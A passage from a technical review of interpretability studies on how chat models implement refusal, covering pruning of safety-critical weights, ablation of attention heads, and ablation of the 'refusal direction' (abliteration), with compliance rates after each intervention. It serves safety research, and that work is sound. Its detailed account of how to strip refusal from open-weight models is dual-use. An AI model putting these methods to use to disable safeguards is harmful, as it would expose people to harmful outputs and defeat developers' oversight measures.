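Removing the weights with the lowest safety scores instead made the 7B model slightly more resistant to an attack that samples several answers and succeeds if any is harmful. Accuracy stayed above 50%, whereas removing a random 10% of weights pushed it below that level. Wei and colleagues suggest that some of the low-scoring weights work against safety. The evidence for this is weak, because in the 13B model, choosing the weights by SNIP score improved robustness only slightly, and choosing them by Wanda score reduced it.

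### Freezing the safety-critical weights

If refusal depends on a few weights, freezing them might protect it. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores in the 7B model and fine-tuning the rest on small numbers of examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Such training can weaken refusal even when the examples are harmless. The table gives harmful compliance on ordinary prompts.

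| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably with 10 examples but made little difference with 100. The paper describes these percentages as shares of the safety-critical weights, but they appear to be shares of the whole model. The layers Wei and colleagues scored hold about 96.1% of the weights in Llama 2 7B, and 70% of 96.1% is 67.3%. If so, fine-tuning removed most refusals by changing only a third of the model, even though the frozen part was far larger than the 3% whose removal had disabled refusal.

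Freezing safety-relevant weights can fail, as a small example shows. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is higher than its compliance score of 4, and the refusal score is a frozen weight of 3 times an incoming signal of 2, which makes 6. Fine-tuning can halve the signal, which lowers the refusal score to 3, or it can raise the compliance score to 7. The model complies in both cases, although the frozen weight is still 3. Removing one necessary weight is enough to break a mechanism, but freezing that weight does not protect the mechanism unless everything else it needs is protected too. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safeguard, though they did not trace any.

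Later studies disagree on whether freezing safety-related components preserves refusal during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies in which freezing safety-related neurons or layers preserved refusal. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites another negative result alongside that of Wei and colleagues. The positive studies froze different kinds of components, which may explain some of the disagreement. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) instead tries to make refusal less dependent on a few neurons by gradually pruning safety neurons during fine-tuning.

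### What the result implies about post-training

Wei and colleagues showed that refusal in Llama 2 Chat is more fragile than general ability. They did not show that post-training made the model more fragile, because they did not test a base model. They also studied only one model family, and their reliance on keyword matching may have inflated their figures.

Two of the researchers, Boyi Wei and Peter Henderson, later helped repeat the refusal pruning on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 85% to 11% in the Llama model and from 100% to 19% in the Qwen model, while accuracy on trivia questions fell by 5 points in both. A classifier rated how willing and specific the pruned models' answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.78 for Llama and 0.64 for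 Qwen, so many of the answers had real harmful content. The effect therefore extends beyond Llama 2 and is not an artifact of keyword scoring.

A newer pruning method in the same work removed about 2,600 times fewer weights. Refusal fell further, to 6% and 4%, while trivia accuracy dropped by at most one point. So refusal in these models depends on far fewer weights than the 2024 figure of 3% suggests.

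The original method also damaged abilities that standard tests don't cover. After pruning, the Qwen model judged 82% of harmful requests to be harmless, up from 1%. The Llama model made the opposite error, judging 63% of harmless requests to be harmful, up from 2%. Some of the removed weights were evidently involved in recognizing harm as well as in refusing requests. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that finding localized components suggests some refusal behavior is modular, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

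The follow-up work also adds the missing comparison between base and aligned models, but for the weights behind harmful answers rather than refusals. The researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer and measured how much pruning could reduce harmfulness before trivia accuracy fell by 5 points. The reduction was 47.5% in the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 92.2% in its instruct version. The gap was small in Qwen2.5 14B (93.5% versus 96.3%), but that base model already refused or gave warnings in 48% of cases.

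Preference training (DPO) appears to be the main stage that made harmful answering easier to prune from Olmo 3 7B. With refusal disabled and a loss of up to 10 points in trivia accuracy allowed, pruning reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after SFT, 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after RL. Post-training can evidently make a behavior easier to remove without much other damage. But the behavior here is harmful answering, so this change could help a defender, and it is not direct evidence that refusal becomes easier to remove.

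### Whether safety weights have a fixed location

Li and colleagues tested whether Wei and colleagues' method selects the same weights when given different sets of harmful requests. They ran it on ten sets and divided the number of weights selected every time by the number selected at least once. This ratio ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 across four chat models and two scoring methods. After they excluded weights important for utility, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.37. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable safety region, and that one may not exist.

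Their figures do not rule out a common core. Ten random selections of 5% of the weights would have almost no weights in common, so an overlap of 0.15 is far above chance. Li and colleagues compared only the locations of the weights and did not test whether removing each set disables refusal. Removing any one of several small sets might be enough to disable it. Refusal would then be fragile even without a single well-defined location, and freezing one of the sets would offer little protection.

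### Safety neurons in base models

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for whole MLP neurons involved in safety. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with SFT and then with DPO on safety preferences, and ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two stages. They then ran the SFT model and, at every token, replaced the activations of the top neurons with those from the DPO model. Replacing the activations of about 20,000 neurons, between 3% and 6% of the total, recovered more than 90% of the DPO model's safety performance. Doing the same with an equal number of random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect.

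Replacing activations in the base models also made their answers safer. On one test set, this closed 63% to 67% of the gap in safety scores between the base and DPO models. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons are "prevalent in the pre-trained base models".

Because the replacement activations came from the aligned model, the experiment supports a narrower claim, that the base model had neurons that could produce safer answers but did not activate them that way by itself. Chen and colleagues also used a training method that rescales neuron activations and leaves the underlying weights unchanged, so alignment training could only reuse existing neurons. They note that the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, is unknown.

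About 15,000 of the neurons important for safety were also important for helpfulness. Giving them the activations of a model trained for helpfulness made the safety-trained model more helpful but less safe. Removing whole neurons could therefore damage both behaviors, even though Wei and colleagues could partly separate refusal from general ability at the level of single weights.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) compares seven safety-related neurons in base and instruct models. The weights these neurons use to write to the residual stream were nearly the same in both versions, except for one Llama neuron whose output direction changed. But changing the neurons' activations in a base model altered the content of an answer without affecting whether the model refused or complied, while in an instruct model it controlled whether the model did so. The paper interprets this to mean that base models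 already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, and that post-training amplifies this signal until later layers act on it.

Seven neurons are too few to establish this as the general mechanism, but a similar pattern appears outside safety. *H-Neurons* (2025) found that neurons associated with hallucination already predict it in base models and change little during instruction tuning. If refusal works similarly, it could be easy to remove because post-training made it depend on a few existing signals without building a backup mechanism.

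## Switching off attention heads

Wei and colleagues chose attention heads by their activations, and removing those heads disabled refusal less effectively than removing isolated weights. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) chose heads by the effect of ablating them. Their paper, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, makes the strongest case that refusal can depend on a single head. When they switched off one of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B Chat, changing 0.006% of the model's parameters, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 4% to 64%, averaged over three sets of requests. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model built on the Llama 2 base model, it rose from 27% to 55%.

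In this first experiment, the ablated head could differ from one request to the next. Zhou and colleagues ablated each head in turn and compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those of the intact model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t))

where p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t, q(t) is the probability after ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the intact model opens with a refusal word 90% of the time and an agreeing word 10% of the time, and an ablation makes the two equally likely. D is then about 0.37, and it would be 0 if nothing had changed. For each request, they ablated the head with the largest D. They assumed that any departure from the usual refusal was a step toward answering, but a head whose removal garbles the output would also score high.

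In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues ablated the same heads for every request, scoring each head by how much removing it changed the main patterns in the final layer's activations. Ablating the top head raised Llama 2's harmful compliance by 63 points on one set of requests and 58 on another, and ablating three heads raised it by 72 and 68. With four or five, the increase was slightly smaller because the model sometimes produced nonsense, which they did not count as compliance. When they ablated all 1,024 heads one at a time, only a few made a difference, and they were the same ones on both sets. Scores on five general tests fell only a little.

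The size of the effect depends on the prompt. The main experiments used a plain question-and-answer layout instead of Llama 2's chat template, and no system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message). With the official template and a short system prompt, the intact model complied with no harmful requests, and ablation raised compliance to somewhat more than 30%. The scoring matched answers against about 40 key phrases, but treated very short or repetitive answers as harmless. Garbled text was therefore less likely to be counted as compliance than in most keyword-scored studies, although a fluent, harmless answer still could be.

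### Flattening a head and shrinking it

Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of ablating an attention head. At position i, a head gives each token j up to that point a weight a_ij, and the weights add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum Σ a_ij v_j, where v_j is the value vector the head computes from token j. Flattening sets every weight to 1/i, so the output becomes the average of the value vectors. Shrinking keeps the weights but multiplies the output by a number close to zero, which is nearly the same as zero ablation.

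In a four-token prompt, the head might put a weight of 0.94 on one harmful word and 0.02 on each of the other three tokens. If the harmful word contributes 10 along some direction and the others contribute nothing there, the intact head writes 9.4 along that direction. The flattened head weights all four tokens equally, so it writes 2.5 along that direction, plus a quarter of whatever the other tokens contribute in other directions. The shrunken head writes almost nothing.

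The table shows the rise in harmful compliance in percentage points, averaged over ablations of one to five heads. Each range covers two sets of requests.

| Model | Choice of heads | Flattened | Shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Same for all requests | 63 to 68 | 0 to 2 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Separate for each request | 46 to 50 | 22 to 30 |
| Vicuna 7B | Same for all requests | 11 to 33 | 8 to 13 |
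| Vicuna 7B | Separate for each request | 20 to 33 | 10 to 15 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads extract the information that a request is harmful, and that a flattened head can no longer do this. They think shrinking has a weak effect because other parts of the model can make up for a missing output.

This explanation is incomplete because shrinking removes the same information. In the example above, the shrunken head passes on even less about the harmful word than the flattened one does, so if lost information were all that mattered, shrinking should do at least as much damage. Flattening probably does further harm because the head keeps writing to the residual stream, and later layers treat a blend of the whole prompt as the head's normal signal. Li and Janson called this kind of harm spoofing. The choice of heads may also explain part of the gap, since the two ablations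 gave almost entirely different top-ten lists in Llama 2.

The gap also appears mostly in Llama 2. In Vicuna, on one of the two request sets, shrinking heads chosen for all requests raised compliance by 13 points, and flattening them raised it by 11.

### Evidence that the heads come from pretraining

Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the ten highest-scoring heads in Llama 2 Chat and those in Vicuna, whichever ablation they used. The two models had different post-training but the same pretraining, so the heads probably acquired their role before post-training began.

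They then replaced all the attention weights in Llama 2 Chat with those of the base model and left the rest unchanged. The hybrid was nearly as safe as the original chat model, even though flattening one head had removed much of the refusal. The post-training changes that refusal depends on must therefore lie mostly outside attention, probably in the MLP blocks. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that refusal and general ability overlap less in MLP blocks than in attention blocks.

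A third test used only base models, with safety instructions and a few example conversations in the prompt. The Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B base models complied with at most 5% of the harmful requests in any set. A base model can therefore recognize and decline such requests when prompted to.

Together, the three tests suggest that post-training connects refusal to heads that already detect harmful content. They don't show whether post-training makes the model more dependent on those heads, because Zhou and colleagues did not ablate any heads in a base model. The overlap could also arise because the heads handle some basic step in reading a prompt, in which case they would matter in every model built on the same base, even if they had nothing to do with safety.

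### Studies in which removing heads did almost nothing

In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) zeroed up to 20 heads that attend strongly to the system prompt in each of three newer chat models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B). At most one of the 39 to 50 refusals per model turned into compliance. Samples of this size could miss a drop in refusal of a few percentage points, but not a drop of 60. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that zeroing any one of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B left refusal unchanged.

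Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the type of ablation. Zeroing a head amounts to shrinking it, and shrinking heads chosen for all requests never raised compliance in Llama 2 Chat by more than 3 points. Llama 2 Chat and the newer models therefore seem to respond similarly to the same kind of ablation. Srivastava and Panda did not flatten any heads, so it is unknown whether flattening would have the large effect in their three models that it had in Llama 2.

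The choice of heads matters too, since a head can attend to the system prompt without much affecting refusal. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much of their output lay along the refusal direction, separately for each of 50 harmful requests. They then blocked the outputs of the top-ranked heads in Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2 chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Once a moderate number of heads were blocked, a safety classifier judged many more of the answers harmful. In one example, Llama 3 gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads blocked.

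Heavier ablation damaged the models in general. With around 200 heads blocked, their answers became very short or incoherent. Qwen apologized and said it did not understand the question in 4% of cases with 100 heads blocked and in 46% with 200. Keyword matching would have counted those replies as refusals, making safety appear to recover.

Model generation explains less than it first seems to. Llama 3 8B kept its refusals in Srivastava and Panda's experiment but lost many of them in Huang and colleagues'. Flattening affected Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna very differently, even though they date from the same year and share a base model.

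### Redundancy among heads

Redundancy would explain why removing a few heads often has no visible effect. Suppose five heads each add 2 to a refusal score, and the model complies only when the score falls below 5. Removing one head leaves 8 and removing two leaves 6, so the model still refuses. Removing a third leaves 4, and the model complies. A chat model that refuses nearly every harmful request may have a wide margin above its threshold, and counting refusals alone cannot show that margin shrinking.

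*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) distinguishes "detection" heads, which respond to harmful content, from "refusal" heads later in the model, which write along the refusal direction. It measured the signal between them by running the model on a harmful prompt with the detection heads' outputs replaced by those from a matching neutral prompt. In five of six models, this closed 19.5 to 34.6% of the gap between the refusal heads' contributions on harmful and neutral prompts. Inserting the harmful-prompt outputs into the neutral run closed 39.4 to 70.6% of the gap.

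Between about two thirds and four fifths of the refusal heads' signal remained when the detection heads' usual input was removed. Supplying that input also had a larger effect than removing it, as one would expect if several sources can each trigger refusal. The two kinds of head may also explain why Zhou and colleagues found their safety heads mainly in early layers, while Huang and colleagues found theirs in middle and later layers. A method that looks for heads writing along the refusal direction would favor the later group.

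Ablating heads one at a time is a poor way to find backup heads, which become more important when the main heads are removed. GPT-2 Small has eight known backup heads for the task of naming who receives a gift. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup head outranked an ordinary head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it ranked them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed, the figure was 94%. The null result in Qwen2.5 1.5B came from removing heads one at a time, so several heads could still support refusal together.

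Zeroing a head can also strengthen the remaining heads' effect on the output. It usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the rescaling step before the output enlarges everything still in it. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in the small model Pythia 160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The enlargement occurred on all of these tokens under zero ablation and on 91% of them under resample ablation. For another head in the same model, zeroing sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head had been helping to predict it.

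*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that a small fraction of heads in reasoning models push toward compliance. Ablating a mixture of these heads and heads that support refusal could leave the refusal rate unchanged, even if each kind has a large effect on its own.

Post-training also affects how widely refusal is spread across the heads. Huang and colleagues trained their four chat models further on safe responses to 256 harmful instructions, switching off about half the heads at random during this training. Afterwards, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers switched off more heads. General ability barely changed. Llama 3's MMLU score, for example, fell from 65.0% to 63.8%. The comparison was with the original models, so some of the gain may come from the extra safety training and not from switching off heads during it.

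### Heads that carry a user's opinion

Few studies directly compare attention heads in base and chat models for refusal, but one does for sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user states a wrong one. Sycophantic agreement is an alignment failure, so an ablation that reduces it improves the model.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice science questions. They kept those that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the prompt named a wrong option as the user's belief. They then copied each head's output from the run without the stated belief into the run with it, a method called activation patching. Their measure is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the model's original preference for the right answer.

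Some early heads, in the first 17 of the 32 layers, carry the user's opinion. Some late heads retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give, with or without an opinion in the prompt. Zeroing a single early head restored the right answer on up to 44% of the questions and lowered accuracy by at most 6 points when the prompt contained no opinion. The opinion signal was spread over more heads in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

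Chen and colleagues repeated the patching on the Llama 3.1 8B base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both versions. Post-training had therefore not created either group, but it did change the early one. The ten strongest early heads in the chat model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. For the late heads, the two averages were 0.118 and 0.117.

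The doubling is probably somewhat exaggerated, because heads chosen for being strongest in the chat model will tend to look weaker in any other model, if only because of noise. A line fitted through all the early heads puts effects in the chat model at about 1.33 times those in the base model, compared with 1.01 times for late heads. Prompt format may also contribute, since only the chat model's prompt used a template, although the opinion was worded the same way in both.

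The result resembles the evidence on safety neurons, where base models already had the relevant components and post-training gave those components more influence over the answer. Patching cannot establish whether the extra influence makes sycophancy easier to remove, because it measures only the part of a head's output that varies with the opinion, while ablation removes everything the head does. Chen and colleagues ablated heads only in chat models, so they could not compare how much sycophancy the base and chat versions would lose.

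### Whether fine-tuning strengthens self-repair

If post-training makes certain heads stronger, removing them should do more damage, unless later components also compensate more. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) measured both effects in GPT-2 Small. They fine-tuned it on 6,360 sentences in which one person gives something to another. For example, "After Ana and Ben met, Ben handed a key to" should continue with "Ana".

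In this task, attention heads called "name movers" copy the recipient's name into the output, and "negative name movers" suppress it. According to *Copy Suppression*, backup heads do little in the intact model but begin to promote the name once the name movers are switched off.

In one name mover head, self-repair grew roughly in proportion to training time until it shifted abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning increases the number of backup heads, but say this needs more work to confirm. Even so, ablating groups of the original heads changed performance much more after fine-tuning than before.

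Both findings can hold because fine-tuning made every part of the mechanism stronger. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured as a difference in logits, rose from about 3.6 to 11.6 after three passes through the data and to 26.8 after a hundred. To use invented numbers, suppose a head contributes 2 before fine-tuning, and later components restore 1 when it is switched off. After fine-tuning, the head contributes 6 and later components restore 2. Self-repair has doubled, but the share repaired has fallen from a half to a third, and the net loss has grown from 1 to 4. Chhabra and colleagues report an increase in the absolute amount of self-repair, which does not establish that the fine-tuned model repairs a larger share.

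Some of the growth may come from the negative name movers rather than new backup capacity. Fine-tuning strengthened these heads too, and the stronger their opposition, the more of it is released when its target is removed. That would fit the dose account of Ahmad and colleagues, who found that all seven heads that followed their dose rule on this task were counterweights. Fine-tuning also turned one backup head into a regular name mover, raising its direct contribution from 0.4 to 1.8. Because that head is now part of the main mechanism, removing it does more damage than before.

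This evidence applies to refusal only in a limited way. Chhabra and colleagues measured self-repair after training on the task itself, which is much narrower than post-training. A version of GPT-2 Small that other developers had tuned on general instructions also improved at the task, with a logit difference of 5.4, but that doesn't show whether its self-repair changed. The task also depends on one token in a small 2019 model, whereas a chat model can begin to answer a harmful request and still decline partway through. Zhou and colleagues found that the safety heads they identified contribute to such late corrections. When they started the response with an agreement, Llama 2 Chat went on to comply in 35 to 47% of cases, and in 68 to 76% with one of those heads flattened.

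The closest evidence from chat models is Ahmad and colleagues' work on true and false statements, where the compensating effects in Mistral 7B were larger after post-training but made up for a smaller share of the loss. Neither task provides evidence that post-training raises the share a model can repair. To test this for refusal, a study would need to remove the same heads from a base model and its chat version, then compare each head's direct contribution to the refusal signal with the total loss, which none of these studies did.

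## Removing and adding the refusal direction in chat models

Redundancy among attention heads gives little protection against ablating a direction, because this removes everything that heads and MLP blocks write along it, whereas ablating one head leaves the other heads' contributions in place. Arditi and colleagues tested directional ablation on 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen and Yi models were aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models by preference optimization.

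### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful and a set of harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

Suppose the average is (5, 5) for harmful instructions and (2, 1) for harmless ones. Their difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average measures 7 along this direction and the harmless average measures 2.

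Each layer yields its own version of r, so there are many candidates. Arditi and colleagues chose the one that most reduced refusals when ablated, considering only candidates that caused refusals when added and barely changed the model's behavior on harmless instructions when ablated. They chose it using different instructions from those in the final tests. The method can therefore show that a direction controlling refusal exists in each model, but most differences between activations on harmful and harmless instructions may not control refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how to find the direction.

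### Ablating the direction on harmful requests

The first test examined whether refusal depends on the direction. Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 95% of 100 harmful requests when intact and 1% with the direction ablated. A separate safety classifier rated 97% of its answers as safe before ablation and 15% after. Therefore, at least 14% of the answers after ablation were rated safe but were not refusals. For example, when a modified Llama 3 70B was asked for proof that the Earth is flat, it explained that the Earth is round.

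For six of the models, Arditi and colleagues also report harmful compliance on 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Intact, default system prompt | Ablated, default system prompt | Ablated, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
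| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The ablation had much less effect on Llama 2 when the model was given its default system prompt, which includes instructions to avoid harmful content. The same prompt lowered compliance in the ablated Qwen 7B only from 79.2% to 75.5%, so its wording does not fully explain the difference. Across 12 system prompts, compliance averaged 30% in the ablated Llama 2 7B (standard deviation 23 points) and 77% in the ablated Qwen 7B (standard deviation 6 points).

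The ablated Llama 2 models could not represent the direction in any layer, so something else must have kept them from complying with harmful requests. They may have followed the instruction in the system prompt. In Llama 2, refusal depends on the direction mainly when the prompt contains no instruction to be cautious. Such an instruction does not protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model also writes the system prompt.

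*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared newer open-weight models with their predecessors and found that removing refusal by ablation, nicknamed "abliteration", has not become uniformly harder.

### Adding the direction to harmless requests

In the second test, Arditi and colleagues checked whether the direction is enough to cause refusal. Chat models rarely refuse harmless instructions, but adding r to the residual stream made them do so. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

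The direction also tracks refusal in a model whose internals are unmodified. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests normally produce a strong signal along the direction. An adversarial suffix that stopped the model from refusing lowered the signal to about the level for harmless requests, while a random suffix of the same length left it high. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This evidence comes from one suffix in one small model, but it does not depend on ablation, so it avoids pushing activations outside their normal range.

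### Side effects on general ability

Ablating the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability. The table gives percent accuracy before and after ablation for the largest model in each family. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
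| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

On benchmarks other than TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than 1% on average across all 13 models, and the largest single drop was Qwen 7B's on GSM8K, from 48.1% to 41.8%. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA covers conspiracies and stereotypes, where a model with safeguards might well answer differently from one without.

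In Llama 3 8B, the ablation removed 99% of refusals and about 2% of the MMLU score above guessing, which gives a selectivity of roughly 50. The same calculation gave about 2.7 for the weights that Wei and colleagues removed from Llama 2 Chat. The figure of 50 is imprecise because dividing by such a small loss magnifies any noise in that loss. But the gap is wide enough to conclude that directional ablation separates refusal from general ability much more cleanly than weight pruning did.

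Ablation also affects harmless requests less than subtracting r does, and the two disable refusal about equally well. In the example above, ablation sets the amount along the direction to 0, which changes the average harmless request by only 2. Subtracting r lowers every request by 5, which moves the harmful average from 7 to the normal harmless value of 2 but pushes the harmless average down to −3. Consistent with this, Llama 3 8B's loss on its own answers to harmless instructions (lower is better) rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after ablation and to 0.441 after subtraction.

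### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

The title of Arditi and colleagues' paper claims that whatever a model computes about a request must pass through one direction to cause a refusal, so blocking that direction prevents the refusal. This does not imply that the model's knowledge of harm is stored in that direction, or that no other direction can control refusal.

One small test suggests that a model can still identify requests it should reject after losing its refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from Llama 3 8B and asked which of five requests it should reject. It picked the same three as the intact model, including a request for firebomb instructions, although the reasons it gave no longer made sense. It could also repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked, so the ablation had not merely blocked certain words.

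Arditi and colleagues leave open what the direction represents. They computed it by comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it could represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as "refuse". They also found it already in base models, which makes it less likely to be purely a product of refusal training.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing activations at two points in the prompt. Activations at the end of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers, clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests at the first point and with accepted requests at the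 second. Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the first point gives a harmfulness direction.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates cannot distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

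A reader objected to this test in the comments on a LessWrong post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointing out that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction seems to work shallowly, by making the model produce refusal words, which can include "No". That weakens the finding about the refusal direction. If the direction promotes the word "No", the answer would stay at "No" even if the model's judgment had changed. The finding about the harmfulness direction still holds, because adding that direction produced "Certainly", which a push toward refusal words would not explain.

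In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B have the highest cosine similarity in the middle layers and are nearly at right angles in the late ones. The same general pattern appeared in five model families. Arditi and colleagues took their direction for the closely related Llama 3 8B from the middle of the network, so it probably mixes the two signals. This may be why its meaning was hard to determine.

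The separation could also reconcile two earlier findings. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction, whereas Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that such suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. They can both be right if a suffix interferes with refusal without changing the model's judgment of harm.

The fragile part, then, is the link between recognizing harm and acting on it. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal judgment of harm. They used that judgment to detect harmful requests, and it performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained for the purpose. On requests disguised with persuasive language, the detector built from Qwen2 was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. A developer who hosts a model could use such a detector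 as a second safeguard, but someone running their own copy of an open-weight model could leave it out.

### Several directions that control refusal

Arditi and colleagues showed that each model has a direction controlling refusal, but they did not show that it has only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization, instead of averaging activations, to search for other directions that disable refusal when ablated, cause it when added, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. The direction they found for each model lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than the difference-in-means direction did. Some of the side effects in the earlier work therefore came from an imprecise estimate of the direction.

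They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called cones. A cone contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the vectors b are at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. If b₁ and b₂ span a cone, then 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ should control refusal too. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, although larger Qwen models held up better than smaller ones.

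Ablating almost any single direction in a good cone disables refusal, so a five-dimensional cone does not give a model five safeguards that back each other up. For that, an attacker would have to ablate all five directions to disable refusal.

Directions at right angles can also depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one, the signal along another weakened in later layers, because those layers compute their outputs from the altered stream. They therefore defined a stricter kind of independence. Directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer,

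cos(x, a) = cos(x₋b, a) and cos(x, b) = cos(x₋a, b)

where x is the residual stream in the intact model, x₋b is the stream when b is ablated, and x₋a is the stream when a is ablated. In words, removing either direction leaves the signal along the other unchanged.

Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that nearly met this condition and still affected refusal, though each new one was weaker than the last. Ablating the first produced harmful answers about 36% of the time. In Gemma 2 2B, harmful compliance rose as they ablated more of these directions together, but they had to ablate four before it was higher than when they ablated the difference-in-means direction alone. They conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

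However, those mechanisms are not independent safeguards. By construction, ablating the difference-in-means direction leaves the signals along the other directions almost unchanged, yet the model gives more harmful answers than it does after ablating any three of those directions. The remaining signals contribute to refusal but are evidently too weak to sustain it on their own. Stronger signals may exist, since all the searches used the same example answers as targets, and Wollschläger and colleagues note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

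### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as an incomplete question or a task they cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

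The directions had similar effects when added. In Gemma, each one raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful requests and 93–100% on harmless ones. The refusals differed only in style. For instance, the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while others led the model to cite the law or its lack of a body. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but Joad and colleagues report that weaker additions produced broadly the same trade-off between refusing harmful and harmless requests. The effects were less similar in the other models. Joad and colleagues had built the test set so that the intact models refused exactly half of the harmful requests, and adding the direction for incomplete requests to Qwen left that rate at 50%.

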